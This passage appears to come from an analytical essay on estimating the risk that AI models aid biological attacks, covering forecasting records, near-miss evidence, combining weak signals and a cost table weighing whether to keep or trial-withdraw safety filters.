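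Past warnings about terrorism show why an unexplained number deserves little weight. A US commission said that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the commission's report ran to over 100 pages but explained the estimate only by saying that the commission had talked to many experts. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model of events that have never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

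The forecasters' record on AI gives some reason for the same caution. They expected a model to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work. Because these errors run in opposite directions, there is no obvious way to correct the risk estimates for them.

The forecasts agree more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk than on how large the risk is. In the scenarios these panels considered, much more helpful AI multiplied the risk by between two and seven. These estimates are useful to a company whose model is approaching such a capability, but the company still doesn't know whether the risk starts at one in a hundred or one in 20,000.

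### Evidence that can stand in for counts

JASON did leave one way forward, since rare events may be related to common ones that researchers can model reliably. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used data on terrorist attacks to forecast the chance of another on the scale of September 11. The general idea is to estimate how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose 20 attacks a year kill at least 10 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks 20 times as rare. Then one attack a year would kill at least 100 people, and one every 20 years would kill at least 1,000. If each tenfold increase made attacks only 10 times as rare, an attack that kills at least 1,000 would come every five years, so a modest error in estimating how quickly attacks become rarer has a large effect on the forecast.

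Estimating the risk of large events from the record of small ones works less well for epidemics. There have been few biological attacks of any size to extrapolate from, and small ones may be a poor guide to large ones. Anthrax in a letter harms the people exposed to it, while a contagious virus can spread from one person to millions.

Researchers can instead count the earlier steps on the path to a catastrophe. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recommends analysing the whole chain, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, and not just the information a model can provide. Suppose ten people a year get dangerous biological help from a model with safeguards, and one in 1,000 of them goes on to cause a catastrophe, which averages one catastrophe a century. If the company loosens the safeguard and 60 people a year get the same help, the rate rises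 to six a century. Nobody could detect that change by waiting for catastrophes, but if the company searched its logs for these people, the rise from 10 to 60 would be clear from about three months of data before the change and three months after.

The one-in-1,000 figure is the weak point of this estimate. The extra 50 people may be less skilled or less determined than the original ten, in which case the risk would rise less than sixfold. Righetti warned his reviewers about the opposite mistake, underestimating the danger by multiplying average failure rates. People who overcome one obstacle tend to be unusually capable, so the next obstacle stops fewer of them than it would stop in the general population.

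Arrests, closed accounts and refused DNA orders record attempts stopped early. They give a minimum for how many people are trying, one of the quantities for which Righetti found the weakest evidence. They are less useful for estimating the chance of success, because a person arrested with a plan but no equipment might never have got further.

Near misses, in which an attempt fails only at a late stage, are more informative about the chance of success than early failures are. Ten plots that fail because a DNA company rejects an order are more worrying than ten that end at a chatbot's first refusal, since fewer obstacles remained. If an attacker fails because a freezer breaks down, the defences did not stop the attempt, and the next attacker may not have the same problem. A near miss is partly reassuring if the attacker was stopped by a check that catches 99 percent of dangerous DNA orders.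 A rising number of near misses could mean more attempts, weaker early defences or better detection, so investigators need to record where each attempt stopped and why.

Several weak signals can together outweigh a single dramatic one. If three independent findings each favour a high risk over a low one by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), which is more than the 5 to 1 from an actual epidemic in the earlier comparison. This multiplication works only if the findings are independent, and three tests of one model on similar virology questions are closer to one finding than to three.

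A "non-significant" trial can be one of these signals. Hong and colleagues' completion counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, and nearly 40 times as likely as if it raised the rate fivefold. (The calculation uses the best-fitting underlying success rate for each possibility.) The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but strong evidence against a fivefold gain, for novices using mid-2025 models. It was reasonable to lower forecasts of the overall risk slightly in response.

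### Who should bear the burden of proof

Some people would keep a safeguard against catastrophe until someone shows that it is unnecessary. They argue that a mistaken withdrawal could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that evidence from an epidemic would come too late for its victims. Others would require evidence that a safeguard does some good before it burdens researchers and patients. Peppin and colleagues come close to this view. They concluded in December 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and wanted policy to focus on sounder threat models and better tests. Their request for better evidence still holds, but their judgement of the risk is out of date because the research they reviewed predates o3's result on the virology test.

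Safeguards can also lead to deaths. Chan and colleagues point out that the models that raise concerns about weapons also speed up vaccine and antimicrobial design and disease surveillance. Indiscriminate limits on models' capabilities would therefore reduce protection against epidemics. A filter that delays a vaccine could do harm that is as permanent as an attack's and hard to trace back to the filter.

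A decade without a catastrophe can't show whether a safeguard helps or is needless. If either side insists on counting catastrophes, its starting position therefore decides whether the safeguard stays. A rule that keeps a safeguard until it is shown to be needless would keep it however burdensome it was, while a rule that requires proof that a safeguard helps would never allow it.

A hypothetical example shows when each rule makes sense. A safeguard costs 100 units a year in blocked legitimate work. There is an even chance that it prevents 400 units of harm a year and an even chance that it prevents nothing. These are the total losses over ten years:

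| Policy | If the safeguard does nothing | If it prevents 400 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withdraw it for good | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Withdraw it for six months, then restore it if harm has risen | 0 | 1,150 | 575 |

The trial withdrawal has the lowest average loss. If the safeguard works, the company incurs 200 units of harm in six months and then spends 950 on the remaining nine and a half years of protection. If the safeguard does nothing, the company saves its whole cost. Demanding proof before trying a looser filter would be unreasonable for a common, mild and quickly visible harm, such as crude insults from a chatbot.

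Suppose that the 400 units are a 0.4 percent annual chance of a disaster that costs 100,000. Even if the safeguard works, a six-month trial without it has a 99.8 percent chance of passing without a disaster. A company that took such a trial as proof that the safeguard was useless would almost always end up with the policy in the second row, which has the highest average loss. Because the trial would teach the company almost nothing, the choice is between the first two rows, and keeping the safeguard is better. But if the safeguard cost 250 units a year, ten years of it would cost 2,500, and withdrawing it would be better.

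The trial is also impossible if the company can't restore the safeguard, as when it has published the model's weights. Restoring a filter on the company's own servers is only a partial remedy, because attackers keep what they learned during the lapse, and restoring the filter can't undo an epidemic.

High stakes don't justify every precaution. Righetti estimates that his scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, and argues that governments should weigh this against other health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics. He favours targeted measures, such as filters for dangerous biology and controlled access, and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. Such measures reduce the harm done whether the risk has been overestimated or underestimated. For example, if vetted virologists can still use the full model, a filter that later proves needless will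 have held up less research.

Supporters of either rule could make their position testable by announcing in advance what evidence would change their minds. A company that keeps its biology filter might agree to relax it if a large trial with trained biologists ruled out any important uplift, or if screening by DNA companies stopped nearly every suspicious order in covert tests. One that wants to drop the filter might agree to keep it if a trial found a fivefold gain among novices, or if its logs showed people returning over several weeks for help with the same dangerous project.
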